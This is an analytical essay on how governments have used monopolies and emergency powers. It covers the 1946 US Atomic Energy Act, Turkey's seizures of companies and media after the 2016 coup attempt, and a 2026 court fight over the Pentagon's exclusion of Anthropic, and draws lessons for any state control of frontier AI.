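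Both objections had some effect. Senators added a committee of Army and Navy representatives that could take disputes with the Commission to the secretaries of those departments, who could take them to the president. According to the American Physical Society, a spy case in February 1946 led to changes in the secrecy provisions. The final penalties were harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated. That bill's maximum prison term was five years according to the museum and ten according to the Atomic Archive. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington on behalf of a group of scientists, told The Harvard Crimson that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*).

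### How the checks worked in practice

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After an initial period, their terms were to end in different years, so a new president could not replace them all at once.

Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five seats from either house. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could subpoena witnesses and documents. Some members of Congress worried about how much power they were giving the Commission. Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican representative, spoke of its "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but also feared for national security without it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease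 may explain why so many members wanted a strong committee to watch the Commission.

Truman's opponents soon had a chance to use these powers. The Republicans took control of Congress in January 1947, the same month the Commission began work, and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper became the committee's first Republican chairman. The hearings on Truman's nominees ran from 27 January to 4 March, according to Hewlett and Duncan's history of the Commission, *Atomic Shield*, and the Senate then confirmed the nominees. In 1949, back in the minority, Hickenlooper accused the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement", and the committee investigated.

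The committee's record as a watchdog is mixed, though. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1961 study that found the committee relatively passive until late 1949. After that it pushed the Commission to expand its programmes and often defended the Commission against the rest of Congress. Members of both parties wanted more nuclear weapons and, later, more nuclear power. The committee gave the president's opponents much more of a say than it gave people who doubted the nuclear programme.

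The Joint Committee also kept information from other legislators. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. By then critics saw both the Joint Committee and the Commission as promoters of the industry they were supposed to supervise. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and the Joint Committee in 1977.

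### Isotopes for universities and loyalty checks for scientists

Nuclear reactors can make radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of ordinary elements. Researchers use them to follow a substance through a plant or an animal, and doctors use some of them to treat cancer. The Act allowed the Commission to distribute them and required it to give preference to research and medicine. It also required the Commission to supply enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", but barred it from giving any applicant enough for a bomb.

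The first shipment of radioisotopes left Oak Ridge on 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Act, and went to a cancer hospital in St Louis. The historian Angela Creager counts nearly 64,000 shipments by 1955. The Commission also taught people how to use radioisotopes. *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?* reports that 194 scientists and technicians took a four-week course in radiation safety in 1950, and that 25 universities took part in the training programmes at Oak Ridge.

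Officials could be generous with radioactive material even while working under secrecy. According to an *Editorial* in a medical physics journal, a physicist named Grimmett visited Oak Ridge in late 1949 to ask for 10 curies of radioactive cobalt for a cancer treatment machine he was designing for a Houston hospital. Officials raised the amount to 1,000. But because Grimmett was not an American citizen, they had to arrange the visit secretly and meet him in a part of the research hospital that was still under construction.

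Scientists who needed restricted data faced a stricter condition, an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty". In 1949 newspapers and politicians discovered that Hans Freistadt, a communist graduate student in North Carolina, held a Commission fellowship for unclassified physics. The Commission began to demand loyalty oaths from its fellows, and Congress then required FBI investigations of them too, even if they had no access to secrets. In this case Congress, which was supposed to guard against abuse of the monopoly, made academic access worse.

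The best-known victim was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the Commission's main scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He also made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who opposed sending isotopes to other countries. At a Joint Committee hearing that year, Oppenheimer ridiculed Strauss's concern, saying that a shovel or a bottle of beer could also be used for atomic energy. Strauss became chairman of the Commission in 1953.

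In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and a three-member board held a hearing in April and May 1954. The board had studied FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI was listening to his conversations with those lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, citing his past associations with communists and his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Commission upheld the result four to one, the day before his clearance would have expired anyway. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

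Oppenheimer kept his academic post and could still speak in public. But he lost access to the information that arguments about nuclear weapons depended on, and other scientists saw what might happen to them if they gave unwelcome advice. The formal checks did not protect him, even though Truman, not Eisenhower, had appointed three of the five commissioners. Two of those three voted against him.

### The 1954 Act lets companies back in

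Two months after the Oppenheimer decision, Congress replaced the 1946 law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which allowed companies to build and own nuclear reactors if they had a licence. It also loosened the patent rules (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, *Atomic Energy Acts*). By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, so the United States had less of a secret to protect, and the government wanted private money for nuclear power.

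The government still owned the fuel and let companies use it. Congress ended that compulsory ownership on 26 August 1964, according to a note to the federal code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Weapons and restricted data stayed under government control. The 1954 Act is still in force, and Congress amended it as recently as July 2024.

Private industry returned in stages over 18 years, each time because a majority in Congress voted for it. Because the Act had no sunset clause, opponents of the monopoly had to win a vote to end it, rather than supporters having to win one to keep it. The president could also have vetoed the opponents' bill.

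### Results on the five tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Pass | The same rules covered everyone, and few private owners had anything to lose |
| Due process | Pass for property, fail for Oppenheimer | Owners could sue for compensation, but Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see the evidence against him |
| End date | Fail | The monopoly lasted until Congress passed new laws |
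| Oversight by rivals | Pass, with weaknesses | The opposition had guaranteed seats and access to secrets, but the committee grew close to the Commission |
| Opposition and academic access | Mixed | Universities received isotopes, but loyalty checks spread to unclassified research and a prominent critic lost his clearance |

Nothing forced Congress to revise the Act, though its opening section described atomic energy law as "subject to revision from time to time". The closest it came to an end date was in its ban on exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries, which would last until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. That at least left the decision with the legislature rather than with the agency that held the power.

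The monopoly failed the end-date test for many years without entrenching anyone. Perhaps a sunset clause matters less than oversight by rivals. Truman's opponents were running the Joint Committee within six months of the Act. They had a legal right to the Commission's secrets and could threaten its budget and nominees. A president who tried to misuse the Commission against them would have had trouble hiding it.

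The timing makes this explanation less convincing. The committee was most passive in the first three years, when the monopoly was new and a president had the best opportunity to abuse it. If strong oversight was what protected elections, those years should have been dangerous, and there is little sign that they were.

Perhaps more importantly, a monopoly on bomb material gave a president little leverage over domestic politics. He could not use plutonium to monitor voters or write propaganda, and newspapers did not need it to criticise the government. The monopoly did add to the president's power. The Act let him order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, and from Eisenhower's time onwards the military held nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. But the weapons were of little use for winning an election, and the winner of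 the next election gained control of them.

Oppenheimer's case fits this second explanation better. The government had leverage over nuclear scientists because they needed its permission for some of their work. It used that leverage against a critic, and a bipartisan committee did not prevent it. If the monopoly had covered something that every politician and journalist needed, more of the government's critics might have been vulnerable in the same way. One case cannot prove this, especially since suspected communists in the early 1950s also fared badly in many jobs unrelated to atomic energy.

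### Why AI is a different kind of monopoly

People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) usually have the wartime programme in mind. The government monopoly that followed it may look like a reassuring precedent, because American democracy survived it. The two technologies are similar in some ways. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that advanced chips and enriched uranium are both physical inputs that are hard to produce, so a government may be able to control who gets them. Chips could be easier to control than uranium, because some steps in making them depend on a single company. Proposals for international inspection of AI compute are also based on the similarity between chips and uranium.

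But AI would give a government much more leverage at home than fissionable material did. The Joint Committee's members did not need fissionable material to question witnesses or run for re-election, whereas politicians and their staff may need capable AI for both. A government with the only frontier models could also use them for surveillance, propaganda and routine administration. If the second explanation of the 1946 case is right, its good outcome depended on the monopoly giving the government little leverage at home, which would not be true of a monopoly on AI.

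*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the dominance of private industry among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb plants, and almost nobody outside it was using fissionable material. A government takeover of frontier compute now would remove tools that newspapers, campaigns and universities already use, or make their access depend on the government's permission.

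Isotopes are also an imperfect model for academic access. The Commission could send a university a small amount of radioactive carbon, which it knew nobody could make into a bomb, and the university used it in its own laboratory. The Commission could inspect the work and recall the material, but it did not watch every experiment. Researchers who use a model on a government cluster, by contrast, send every request to a machine that the government controls. Officials could record the requests, slow down the work or cut off a single research group. The Act's preference for research would therefore not be enough for AI. Researchers would also need rules on who can read their requests and a way to challenge being cut off.

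The lack of an end date is more serious when the technology changes quickly. Congress took eight years to let companies own reactors and another ten to let them own the fuel. The Joint Committee took about three years to become assertive. AI models can improve a great deal in a few months, so several generations of models could pass before a legislature moving as slowly as Congress did learned how to supervise the people in charge of them.

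## Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt: a real threat and the seizure of opponents' assets

On the night of 15 July 2016, a group of Turkish officers bombed parliament, blocked roads and bridges and took over a television station to try to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. They failed within hours, but about 250 people died. The government then used emergency powers to close universities, newspapers and charities and to take over hundreds of companies. Many of these had links to the movement it blamed for the coup attempt, but the government also used the powers against critics with no apparent connection to the movement.

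This makes Turkey harder to judge than the American cases. A government can face a real danger and also use it as a pretext, so showing that the danger existed does little to establish why the government acted.

### The Koza İpek takeover of October 2015

Fethullah Gülen, an Islamic preacher living in the United States, led a movement that ran schools, charities and businesses in Turkey. His followers also held jobs throughout the police, the courts and the army, and for years they were Erdoğan's allies. In December 2013 prosecutors accused people close to the government of corruption, and Erdoğan treated the investigation as a plot by the movement. In May 2015 the state's Savings Deposit Insurance Fund (TMSF) took over the Gülen-linked Bank Asya, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group run by Turkish exiles. The TMSF insures deposits and takes over troubled banks,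 so controlling a bank was within its normal role.

The next large takeover involved newspapers. On 26 October 2015, a court in Ankara handed Koza İpek, a group of 22 companies, to trustees. The court said it acted "to prevent crime and to protect evidence" (Human Rights Watch, 2015) and cited an alleged coup plot by Gülen's followers. The trustees moved in the next day, five days before Turkey's parliamentary election on 1 November.

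Koza İpek owned two newspapers, Bugün and Millet, and two television channels, Bugün TV and Kanaltürk, all critical of the government. Al-Monitor (2015) reports that overnight the newspapers became pro-government and the channels began showing documentaries. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2015), a statement from the same week, called the takeover an attack on journalists. All four outlets closed about four months later.

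Protecting evidence could justify copying hard drives or freezing accounts, but it does not explain why the trustees needed to change what the newspapers printed in the last week of an election campaign. A plot inside the army would not explain that change either, even if prosecutors had been right about the movement, as a supporter of the government could argue after July 2016.

The takeover also relied on ordinary criminal procedure, with no state of emergency. By July 2016, observers already had an example of how the government would use control of a newspaper that criticized it.

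### From decree to state ownership

The government declared a three-month state of emergency on 20 July 2016, and parliament approved it the same day. Under the constitution at the time, this allowed ministers to issue decrees with the force of law. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) is the fullest early account of how they used this power. The Commission is a panel of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, which established the European Court of Human Rights.

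Decree Law 667 took effect on 23 July, eight days after the coup attempt. It permanently closed more than 2,000 private institutions, including 934 schools, 1,125 associations, 104 foundations, 35 health institutions and 15 universities. Decree Law 668 soon added media outlets to the closures. The state took everything these organisations owned without compensation. The first decree also barred anyone from claiming the closed institutions' debts from the Treasury, so a supplier with an unpaid bill could lose money despite having done nothing wrong.

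Commercial companies usually came under state control less directly. A court first appointed trustees to run a company because of its alleged links to a terrorist organisation. Decree Law 674, of 1 September, then required judges to transfer the trustees' powers to the TMSF. Koza İpek and the conglomerate Boydak Holding were among the companies transferred to the fund within days, according to the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2016). On 4 October the fund's chairman put the total at 252 companies, Al-Monitor (2016) reported.

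The TMSF could sell a company or keep running it. By November, potential buyers were waiting for auctions, according to Daily Sabah's *Buyers line up for companies transferred to TMSF over FETÖ links* (2016). One large business group wanted the furniture maker İstikbal. Most trials connected with the coup attempt were still under way.

By May 2017 the authorities had seized or appointed administrators to 879 companies, with assets of 40.3 billion lira (about $11 billion) and nearly 45,000 workers, according to the TMSF's quarterly report, as cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey seized 879 companies since failed coup, worth 40.3 bln lira*. The article also counts 147 media companies shut in the same period. Turkish Minute's *Turkey seized $14 billion in Gülen-linked assets after coup attempt* (2025) quotes the state news agency's later, lower count of 784 companies, worth 42.3 billion lira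 when the state took them over.

Lepan (2020), writing in Daily Sabah, praised the fund's results. The fund was then running 796 companies, which had assets of 61.2 billion lira and had made a profit of 2.53 billion lira in 2019. The companies' assets had grown in lira, but the lira had lost more than half its value against the dollar since 2016, so their dollar value had probably fallen.

The owners of these companies received nothing comparable to the rent and guarantee of good repair that American railway owners received. The state controlled their businesses for as long as their cases lasted, so it had little reason to resolve them quickly.

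### The Venice Commission's objections and the government's reply

The Venice Commission accepted "without any reservation" that the coup attempt was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. It thought Turkey needed to quickly remove the conspirators from the army, police and courts. It also took into account the government's allegations that Gülen's followers had rigged entrance exams for state jobs and fabricated evidence against political opponents. It mainly criticized the government's choice of measures.

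A 1983 Turkish law allowed the authorities to suspend an association's activities in an emergency for up to three months, after considering its individual case. The 2016 decrees instead dissolved associations permanently. The Venice Commission argued that suspending organisations, freezing their assets and appointing temporary administrators would have been just as effective against another coup. If so, a government worried only about its safety would have lost little by choosing temporary measures. The decision to confiscate everything is therefore some evidence of another purpose, or at least of indifference to whether the owners were innocent.

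However, the Koza İpek case shows a weakness in one of these alternatives, temporary administration. An administrator can run a furniture factory during a trial and hand it back in working order, but an owner who wins in court cannot recover a newspaper that followed the government's line for four months and then closed. The Commission wanted administrators to do only what an organisation needed to survive until a court heard its case. For a newspaper, that would have to mean leaving the editors alone. Similarly, an administrator of an AI cluster could guard the weights and keep the machines running without choosing which customers to serve.

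The Commission also objected to the decrees' lists of closures and dismissals because they gave no individual reasons or evidence, so a closed school or dismissed teacher had nothing specific to challenge. The government maintained that ordinary courts could not review these measures, because the lists were part of legislation. By December 2016 more than 100,000 public employees had lost their jobs. Officials told the Commission that they looked for a combination of signs, such as payments to Bank Asya, use of the messaging app ByLock, a subscription to one of the movement's periodicals or a child at one of its schools.

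Parliament and the Constitutional Court did little to restrain the government. Parliament interrupted its summer recess to approve the state of emergency but not to examine the decrees. It approved the first decree on 18 October, although its rules required a decision within thirty days. On 4 August the Constitutional Court dismissed two of its own members under Decree Law 667. In September the main opposition party asked the Court to review that decree. The Court refused in October, abandoning its earlier view that it could check whether emergency decrees went too far. The Venice Commission concluded that for more than two months the government had been able to make law alone.

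The government answered that it was fighting a secret organisation. It claimed that earlier disciplinary measures had achieved little because Gülen's followers inside the state had obstructed them, and that those who remained might attempt another coup. It also pointed out that it had corrected some mistakes. By December it had reopened 96 schools and other educational institutions and dormitories, and thousands of public employees were back at work.

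A warning before a dismissal might help a conspirator destroy evidence, but that risk justifies only postponing the hearing. The argument for secrecy also weakens as the purge goes on, and the Commission called the fear of a second coup "highly speculative" after so many dismissals and arrests.

### Six years of appeals

In January 2017 the government created an appeals body, the Inquiry Commission on the State of Emergency Measures. The Venice Commission and the Council of Europe's secretary general had encouraged this. Ministers chose five of the inquiry commission's seven members. It accepted its first applications in July 2017, almost a year after the first closures, and decided cases from written files without hearing the applicants.

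The inquiry commission finished its work in January 2023. It had decided 127,292 applications and accepted 17,960, or about 14 per cent. These totals come from the commission's own announcement, as cited in a petition that Turkey's Constitutional Court (2025) published with one of its decisions. Institutions fared much worse than individuals. The decrees had closed 3,046 institutions, and later decrees had reopened 285, according to Dusun Think's account of the commission's 2018 report. The commission ordered the reopening of only 72 more.

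A low success rate could mean that most of the original decisions were right, so the procedure is more informative than the rate. The Turkey Human Rights Litigation Support Project examined 193 applications and the decisions on them. According to the Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Comprehensive Report on Turkey's Inquiry Commission on State of Emergency Measures* (2019), the project found that applicants had to prove they had no links to banned groups without first learning the accusations or evidence against them.

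The inquiry commission's treatment of the "peace academics" is even harder to defend. In early 2016, months before the coup attempt, more than 2,000 academics signed a petition calling on the government to stop its military operations in the mainly Kurdish south-east. Emergency decrees later removed hundreds of them from their universities. The Constitutional Court ruled in July 2019 that the petition was protected speech, and criminal courts acquitted signatories. The commission still began rejecting their appeals in October 2021, according to a separate petition to the Constitutional Court. Alan's *Turkey's state of emergency commission dismisses 4 peace academics' applications* reports four refusals about five years after the academics lost their jobs. The academics had signed publicly, so the government did not need emergency powers to find out what they had done.

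The government defended the inquiry commission by citing the courts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey's emergency state body settles 89% of inquiries*, the commission's 2020 report stated that both the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights recognised it as effective. The Turkish government (2020) made a similar argument when it rejected criticism from the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner as subjective. The European Court had ruled in June 2017 that a dismissed teacher must apply to the inquiry commission before bringing a case to Strasbourg. But the inquiry commission made its first decision that December, so the ruling could not have been a judgment on its record.

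### Kavala and Demirtaş

In two prominent cases from the emergency, the European Court of Human Rights found that detention had an improper purpose under Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither case concerned property.

Turkey jailed Osman Kavala, a businessman who funded civil-society projects, in the autumn of 2017. Prosecutors accused him of organising the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and of involvement in the coup attempt. In December 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found no reasonable suspicion for either accusation. It noted that he was detained more than four years after the protests, and indicted only after Erdoğan had publicly denounced him. It concluded that the authorities wanted to silence Kavala and deter other human rights defenders, and called for his immediate release. A Turkish court instead sentenced him to life imprisonment in April 2022. The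 European Court ruled three months later that Turkey had failed to comply with its judgment.

Selahattin Demirtaş, a leader of the pro-Kurdish party HDP, went to jail in November 2016. In its December 2020 judgment, the Court noted that he was in prison during the campaign for the 2017 constitutional referendum and again during the 2018 presidential election, in which he was a candidate. The Court found that the hidden purpose of his detention was to stifle pluralism and limit political debate.

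These judgments show that the authorities were using exceptional measures against political opponents during the emergency, which makes an innocent explanation for the closure of critical newspapers less likely. They do not prove that the company seizures had the same purpose. Many of the seized companies made furniture or other ordinary goods, and the authorities may have taken them for money, as punishment or out of fear of Gülen's followers.

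### What remained after July 2018

The state of emergency ended in July 2018, after seven extensions. Most of the dismissals and closures stayed in force because the decrees had made them permanent. About 126,000 people had lost public jobs by decree and had not been reinstated by a later one. By the usual estimates, about 6,000 of those dismissed were academics. OMCT's *Legacy of Emergency Decrees in Turkey* notes that dismissal from public office was for life.

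Within weeks, parliament passed Law 7145, which made some emergency powers part of ordinary law, including the power to dismiss public employees. The Constitutional Court struck down many of its provisions in June 2021, almost three years later.

Decree Law 674, which sent companies to the TMSF, also set up a procedure for replacing mayors whom the authorities had suspended for supporting terrorism. According to the Council of Europe, the Venice Commission assessed the effects on local democracy in October 2017 and again found that the authorities had interpreted their powers too broadly.

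The most important change came in April 2017, when a referendum held under the state of emergency approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and moved its powers to the president. The Venice Commission had warned that a state of emergency was not a proper setting for such a vote, in a press release that the opposition party HDP reproduced as *Proposed constitutional amendments in Turkey would be a "dangerous step backwards"*. By the time of the vote, the government had closed well over a hundred media companies. Nobody can show that those companies would have changed the result, but the official margin was less than three percentage points.

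The TMSF kept taking over companies on new grounds. In September 2025 it took over Can Holding, which owned the television channels Habertürk and Show TV, in an investigation into alleged money laundering and tax offences. Neither channel was a leading critic of the government, so the case could be an ordinary criminal one. In October 2025 the fund took over Tele1, a television channel that was a prominent critic. Prosecutors had accused its editor-in-chief, Merdan Yanardağ, of espionage in an investigation that also named Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival. The Stockholm Center for Freedom puts the fund's assets at nearly $20 billion.

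Tele1's case resembles Koza İpek's ten years earlier. In both, the authorities replaced the management of a broadcaster critical of the government during a criminal investigation. By 2025 they no longer needed the coup attempt to justify this.

### Which warning signs came early

| Test | Visible by mid-August 2016 | Clear only later |
|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Fail: decrees named the institutions to close, and the first decree covered terrorism in general as well as the coup attempt | The government used the powers against academics who had signed a peace petition |
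| Due process | Fail: no hearing, individual reasons or compensation | The Constitutional Court refused to review the decrees, and appeals took years |
| End date | Mixed: three months, renewable by parliament, but closures were permanent | Seven extensions, and a law that prolonged some of the powers |
| Oversight by rivals | Weak: parliament approved the emergency but did not meet to examine the decrees | Parliament missed its own deadlines, and ministers chose most of the appeals body |
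| Opposition and academic access | Fail: the state had closed 15 universities and many media outlets | An opposition leader spent two national campaigns in prison |

The state of emergency would have passed a simple version of the end-date test. It had a fixed term, the constitution provided for it, and the legislature had to vote for every extension. The warning sign was Article 2 of Decree Law 667, which permanently closed institutions and gave their property to the state. The test therefore has to cover what a government does with its emergency powers as well as the powers themselves.

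By the end of July 2016, an observer could have seen the permanent confiscations, the missing compensation and the lists of names without knowing Erdoğan's motives. These signs were less conclusive then than they look now, because a frightened government that had just survived an attack on parliament might also have made long lists in a hurry and meant to correct them later. The government's actions as the danger receded help to distinguish panic from an attempt to entrench Erdoğan. It reopened some schools and reinstated thousands of people, but it also dismissed the peace academics, kept most of the property and held a referendum on the president's powers.

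The takeover of the state was incomplete. Opposition candidates won Istanbul and Ankara in the 2019 local elections and kept both cities in 2024, although İmamoğlu, who won Istanbul both times, has been in jail since March 2025. The European Court's judgment in Kavala's case provided stronger proof of improper motives, but it came more than two and a half years after the referendum.

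## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In February and March 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and labelled the company a risk to national security. The government seized no compute, and Anthropic kept its model weights. The dispute matters for judging takeovers because Anthropic argued that the security reason was a pretext for punishing a critic, and American judges had to decide whether it was. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about largely the same events within a month of each other.

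### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

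In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that similar wording be added to every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law would not rule out mass surveillance. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

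Hegseth did not want a supplier to hold a veto over military operations. This is a serious argument in a democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Officials were also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

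On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the same company as a necessity rather than a danger.

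Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two laws.

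Agencies began to comply within hours. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin, a Biden-appointed trial judge in San Francisco, heard the challenge to Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252, a military procurement law. She temporarily blocked all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

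Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 with counterfeit parts and malicious code in mind. Lin held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur.

The government's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a finished model after handing it over. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before installing. The government later stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

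Lin replied that any AI supplier could deliver a flawed model. Anthropic differed only in that officials did not trust it, and Michael's memo based much of that distrust on the company's public statements. The memo described it as acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

She also found signs of pretext in the order of events. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. No agency had documented a supply chain concern about Anthropic before that Friday. Lin inferred that officials had written their reasons to fit a decision Hegseth had already made.

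The government's other actions did not fit a fear of sabotage either. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin also cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

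Hegseth's two threats are strong evidence that sabotage was not the main worry. An official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to supply the armed forces, since compulsion would give it a grievance without making its models any safer. But an official who only wanted to get rid of the contract restrictions could sensibly make both threats, because compulsion would provide Claude without the restrictions and exclusion would make room for a competitor's model without them. Neither the threats nor Michael's friendly email shows whether Hegseth was punishing criticism or bargaining hard.

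Lin needed other evidence to support her finding of retaliation, and the breadth of the bans was some of it. Trump's ban covered agencies with no role in national security, Hegseth's covered business unrelated to the military, and both were permanent. A government that was only bargaining hard might go that far to frighten other suppliers, but it would have less reason to attack Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", as Hegseth did.

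Under the legal test she applied, Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive, not just that it could have. The European Court of Human Rights looks for the predominant purpose, but under the American test even a secondary motive can decide the case if the government would not have acted without it.

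The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the new terms without speaking publicly. Lin was unconvinced, partly because officials had praised Anthropic during the two years it kept its restrictions. Government lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that the government would have excluded Anthropic even if it had signed, which made the refusal to sign a less convincing explanation for the exclusion.

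Officials had also skipped several steps. Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations before the ban, and it learned the factual basis for them only after suing. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent did not discuss any.

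A less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin left the Pentagon free to switch. The government replied that ordinary procurement powers would not adequately address Claude's use in subcontractors' products. This is a reasonable concern, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

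Anthropic lost one claim. Drawing on the steel seizure case of 1952, it argued that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

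### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

The other case concerned a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Congress sent challenges under it straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Three judges heard Anthropic's case: Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, and Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush.

In April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Jones Walker noted that they also acknowledged the case raised "novel and difficult questions".

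On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, with Katsas and Rao in the majority and Henderson dissenting. The decision rests first on the wording of the 2018 law. Section 3252 is about an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, including to deny its function to the user. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He had no doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

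On this reading, it mattered little that Anthropic could not access a model already inside the Pentagon, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would shape those in training. The majority added that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, and that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. In one episode described in Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

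The majority gave the executive much more discretion than Lin had. When Anthropic objected that Hegseth had ignored milder options, the majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every major contractor's every use of Claude. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

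Much of the disagreement is about what follows from that opacity. If nobody can fully inspect an AI model, the Pentagon has to rely on its maker, and it seems reasonable to drop a maker it distrusts. But every frontier model is hard to inspect, and every developer trains in some restrictions. If a law applies to Anthropic for these reasons, it could apply to any of its competitors, which leaves the secretary to choose which companies to exclude.

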